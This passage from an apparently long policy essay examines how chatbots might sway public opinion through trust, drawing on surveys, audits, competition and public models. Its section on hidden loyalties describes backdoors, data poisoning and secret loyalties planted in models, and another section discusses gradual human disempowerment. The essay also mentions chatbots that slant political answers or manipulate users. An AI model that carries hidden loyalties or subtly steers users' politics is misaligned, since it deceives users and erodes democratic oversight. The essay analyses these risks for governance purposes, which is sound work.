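The influence of single conversations fades over months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, and many people don't use chatbots for politics. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 13 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots for news (The Next Web, 2026). If the shared error in the example reached only that 13 per cent, its typical size across the whole population would be 0.65 points, not 5. According to GIJN, chatbot use for news is also growing more slowly than the use of AI tools in general.

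*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion research, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as unsafe replies to people in distress, from risks they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses and priorities for audits, not as settled harms to whole populations. Political influence through trust can fairly be described the same way.

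The 13 per cent figure may understate exposure, though. The nurse wouldn't count her question about hospital funding as using a chatbot for news, and she might come across the chatbot's view of the tax while asking about her pay. Nobody has measured the effect of hundreds of such remarks over several years.

On balance, trust-based influence is partly a separate governance problem. When many people consult the same model, a slant in its answers can reach millions of private conversations at once. Laws about false claims, payments and personal data may not cover such a slant, and finding it requires testing a whole service. Selective facts and private persuasion are older problems, but they make the slant harder to see. Regulators could build on the governance of search engines and feeds, which raises many of the same issues.

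### What different writers would govern

Schneier would regulate the organisations that control AI. In *AI and Trust* he describes today's online services as "double agents" that seem to work for the user while also secretly working for their owners, and he expects the same of AI. One of his examples is a chatbot that biases its explanation of a political issue towards its maker's position, or towards whichever party paid most. He wants laws that require companies to disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He would also impose duties of loyalty on companies that hold people's data.

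Schneier traces the problem to ordinary corporate incentives, so he denies that it has a cause of its own. Those incentives explain slants that make money, but not accidents of training, like the ones in *Loyalty Capture*, which may bring the company no benefit. His remedy still helps with these accidents, because a company that has to answer for its model's biases has a reason to look for them. He also complains that governments regulate AIs instead of the people behind them. This is a little unfair to the EU's AI Act, which places its duties on the companies that provide or use a system.

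Starke and colleagues would have policy focus on people's relationships with AI. RC Trust (2024), a German research centre where several of them work, quotes their call for "proactive, human-centred policies". The risks they name affect individuals within those relationships, so such policies could protect someone from a manipulative AI companion. But a million people could each have a healthy relationship with a chatbot that favours the same side in a vote on a hospital tax, so protecting individuals wouldn't be enough to protect the vote.

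### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats influence through trust as one part of a much larger danger. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't neglect people's needs for long. If AI takes over those roles, that dependence disappears, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and therefore have less need to please their citizens.

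AI companions and advisers matter to this argument because they can influence culture. Most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others, but AI can imitate both cheaply, so people have good reasons to turn to it. Over time, AI systems might provide much of their news, advice, therapy and romance. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who held it also lost the people who could spread it, but an idea that AI systems can spread doesn't depend on people in the same way. Societies also need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam and online radicalisation, and AI may produce new kinds faster than people can learn.

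People as a whole could lose influence without any plot, even if each AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of influence in different parts of society reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and shape public opinion.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this is clearly a separate governance problem, because no rule about a particular product addresses a society that no longer needs its people. But their argument has many steps, and trust in chatbots is only one of them. They support the steps with plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, not with measurements of people losing influence. They call for such measurements, including how common and deep relationships with AI are and how much widely read material comes from people. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual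 disempowerment.

### Hidden loyalties

Other researchers worry about models that secretly serve somebody. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three ways an attacker could turn a model to his own purposes. He could give it a general political bias, plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase, or train it to advance his interests on its own initiative in all sorts of situations. They call this last type a sophisticated secret loyalty, and think current models lack the abilities for it but may develop them soon.

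An attacker might not need much access. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. They also cite a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. A model with a hidden loyalty could therefore influence both voters and officials who trust it.

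They consider political bias the least worrying of the three because standard tests can find it fairly easily. That is encouraging in the hospital tax case, but they mean a bias strong enough to serve a foreign power, and a slight tilt on a local question is harder to detect. They mostly propose security measures: protecting the computers where companies train models, screening training data, testing finished models and monitoring them in use. These measures defend a model against secret or unauthorised changes but do little about a slant that its maker chose openly or produced by accident.

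### Researchers who think the fears are exaggerated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They said that false stories were already plentiful and most people saw few of them because they weren't interested, so a greater supply would change little. This is a good argument about fake news that strangers push at people, but it applies less well to the nurse, who asked for the advice and may receive only accurate statements.

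Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* from a sociologist's perspective. He objects that its feedback loops all make things worse, as if nobody would resist. In the past, people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. How they respond also depends on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a belief that chatbots are manipulative could similarly drive people away from them before the manipulation has much effect.

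Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they say this is not certain, because the companies and governments that might resist also have reasons to adopt AI. Resistance depends mainly on how visible the influence is. People get angry when a companion begs its users to stay, and legislators respond, but a small shared slant made of true statements gives them little to be angry about. Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of advanced AI may itself cause serious social conflict, so his argument is more a reason to doubt one story of decline than a reason to stop worrying.

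### Do people trust chatbots more than institutions?

Headlines about this question often come from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys of about 1,000 people each. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that respondents in the 2025 rounds trusted chatbots more than elected representatives and faith or community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Respondents also trusted chatbots to act in their interests but distrusted the companies that make them.

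CleanTechnica (2026) reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the finding as "thirty percent more people" trusting their chatbot than their representative. Both descriptions could come from a survey in which 58 per cent trusted chatbots and 28 per cent trusted their representatives, but such a survey would not show that 58 per cent trusted chatbots more. Only a minority, just under 38 per cent, thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives.

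American surveys generally show less trust in AI. University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* surveyed adults in December 2025, and Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,501 adults. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* surveyed a random sample of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly.

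| Survey | What it measured | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of South Carolina | High or very high confidence | 34% for AI tools | Similar for major news organisations |
| Government Technology | Trust in the information | 37% for AI searches | 31% US government, 47% local newspapers, 51% local television |
| AP-NORC | High confidence or trust in the information | 9% for AI | 13% for the federal government on elections and politics |
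| Morning Consult | Share who trust it to use AI responsibly, minus share who don't | −14 for AI companies | −22 news organisations, −28 federal government |

Much of the difference between the survey results comes from the wording of the questions. In the AP-NORC survey, 9 per cent were "extremely or very confident" that information from AI is reliable and factual, which is a stricter standard than saying yes to a question about trust. The survey's comparison between AI and the government is also loose, because it asked about the two in different words. AI compares well partly because people trust the alternatives so little. In the same survey, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about elections and politics fell from 22 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2026.

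All these surveys measure attitudes, and people may rely on a source they say they distrust, as many students did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. So 9 per cent is a poor estimate of how many Americans an AI could influence.

The gap between people's trust in chatbots and their trust in the companies that make them matters more for governance than any of the rankings. A chatbot's aims come from how its maker trained and instructed it, so people who trust the chatbot but not the company are in practice trusting the company. Newspaper readers who distrust the owner can read the editorials with that in mind, but chatbot users who think of the chatbot as separate from its maker have no reason to be similarly wary.

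### Audits for political slant

An auditor can look for slant by sending a chatbot pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as asking for the best case for a hospital tax and the best case against it. The auditor then compares how long, how well argued and how hedged the answers are, and how often the chatbot refuses. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind, in which it ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on its own models and several competitors'.

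Auditors can detect a slant that individual users can't see by testing a large sample of answers. If graders score 2,500 answers as leaning one way or the other, an even-handed chatbot would lean each way between 48 and 52 per cent of the time in about 95 out of 100 such tests, so a chatbot that leaned the same way 55 per cent of the time would stand out clearly. The nurse, who asks about the tax only twice, can't detect that slant. Auditors can test for it because their copy of the chatbot has the same slant as everybody else's, which is also why a popular chatbot is risky.

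This advantage weakens when a chatbot adapts to each user. An auditor with a new account won't see what it writes to somebody with a year of shared history, and an annual audit could miss a slant that lasted only for the week before a vote. Auditors also can't define neutrality without taking a position. Giving both sides equal space is fair on a tax but misleading on whether vaccines cause autism. Auditors can avoid some of this problem by testing consistency, for instance whether the chatbot applies the same standard of evidence to both sides. A government that appointed the auditors could still use them to punish answers it disliked, so several independent auditors with published methods would be safer than a single official auditor.

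### Researchers' access to data

Audits show what a chatbot writes but not how it affects people. To measure its effects, researchers need to know how real users' opinions change, ideally with some users randomly assigned to a different version of the service.

The Facebook and Instagram experiments show that this is possible on a large scale, but Meta had to agree to them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, found the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from very large platforms. A similar right for chatbots would involve much more private material, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. Researchers could work with totals instead of transcripts, or send their questions to a secure system that returns only statistics.

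Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* proposes another way to monitor private conversations. It would link AI applications that remember their users to a "Good Samaritan AI", an independent system that would detect risks and intervene. This might help a user in danger, but as a protection for public opinion it would partly recreate the problem, because millions of people would then depend on a few monitoring systems with shared errors of their own.

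### A choice of providers

Competition reduces shared errors if the providers make different mistakes. In the earlier example, r was 0.25 and one chatbot served everyone, which gave a typical average error of 5 points. If four chatbots each served a quarter of the people and their errors were unrelated, the typical average error would fall to 5/√4, or 2.5 points.

This benefit would shrink if one provider dominated or if providers made similar mistakes. If one provider had 70 per cent of the users and three others had 10 per cent each, the average error would be about 3.6 points. The University of South Carolina found that ChatGPT still dominates in the United States, though others have gained on it. Providers also learn from much of the same text and use similar training methods, so their mistakes are probably alike. If four providers had equal shares of users and their shared errors had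 a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the average error would be about 4.2 points, hardly better than with a single provider.

Users also need to be able to switch chatbots. The nurse would lose a year of shared history if she switched, so a right to move her chatbot's memory to another provider might increase competition more than adding another company to the market. But people may use this freedom to pick a chatbot that agrees with them. Eder and colleagues found that people trust such a model more, so a market with many providers could divide users into loyal audiences that each believe their own chatbot is the fair one, rather than exposing everyone to the same slant.

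### Publicly owned models

Schneier's last proposal is a public AI model, by which he means one that universities, non-profit groups or governments build for the public, with political accountability, openness and access for everyone. A company's free chatbot doesn't meet this definition, nor does a commercial model that a government has licensed or an open-source model that anyone may modify. A public model would give people an alternative to corporate models and give smaller companies something to build on.

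In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, and published how they had trained it. It was less capable than the leading commercial models, and few people will choose a weaker assistant on principle. A public model could still be useful with few users, because auditors could compare commercial models' answers with those of a model whose training they can inspect.

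Public ownership changes who might abuse people's trust but doesn't remove the temptation. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a society uses the state to correct its culture, it comes to depend more heavily on the state behaving well. A governing party that controlled the national chatbot could bias its answers on the hospital tax as easily as a company could. Some countries with the same worry about public broadcasters have given them independent boards and protected funding, with mixed success. In the United States, a government model would also start with very little public trust.

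### The cost of too little trust

Teaching everyone to distrust chatbots would be an easy way to reduce their influence, and many people are already becoming more distrustful. The University of South Carolina found that distrust as a reason for not using AI had doubled within a year, growing faster than any other reason. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans' views of AI lean negative, even among younger adults, although more people are using chatbots.

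General distrust has a downside, because good advice reaches many people at once just as bad advice does. A chatbot that correctly explains how to register to vote, or who qualifies for a benefit, helps millions of users. Suspicion can also keep people from correcting their errors. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT's politics left more people with mistaken beliefs about economics.

AP-NORC found that 46 per cent of Americans expect AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 20 per cent find it easy to check whether information from AI is accurate. People who can't easily check an answer can't tell when to trust it, so a campaign for more suspicion would lead them to reject good answers along with bad ones. Published audits would help them more. If the nurse could look up that her chatbot is even-handed on taxes but favours its maker's position on AI regulation,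 she could rely on it for the hospital vote and look elsewhere for a vote on AI regulation.
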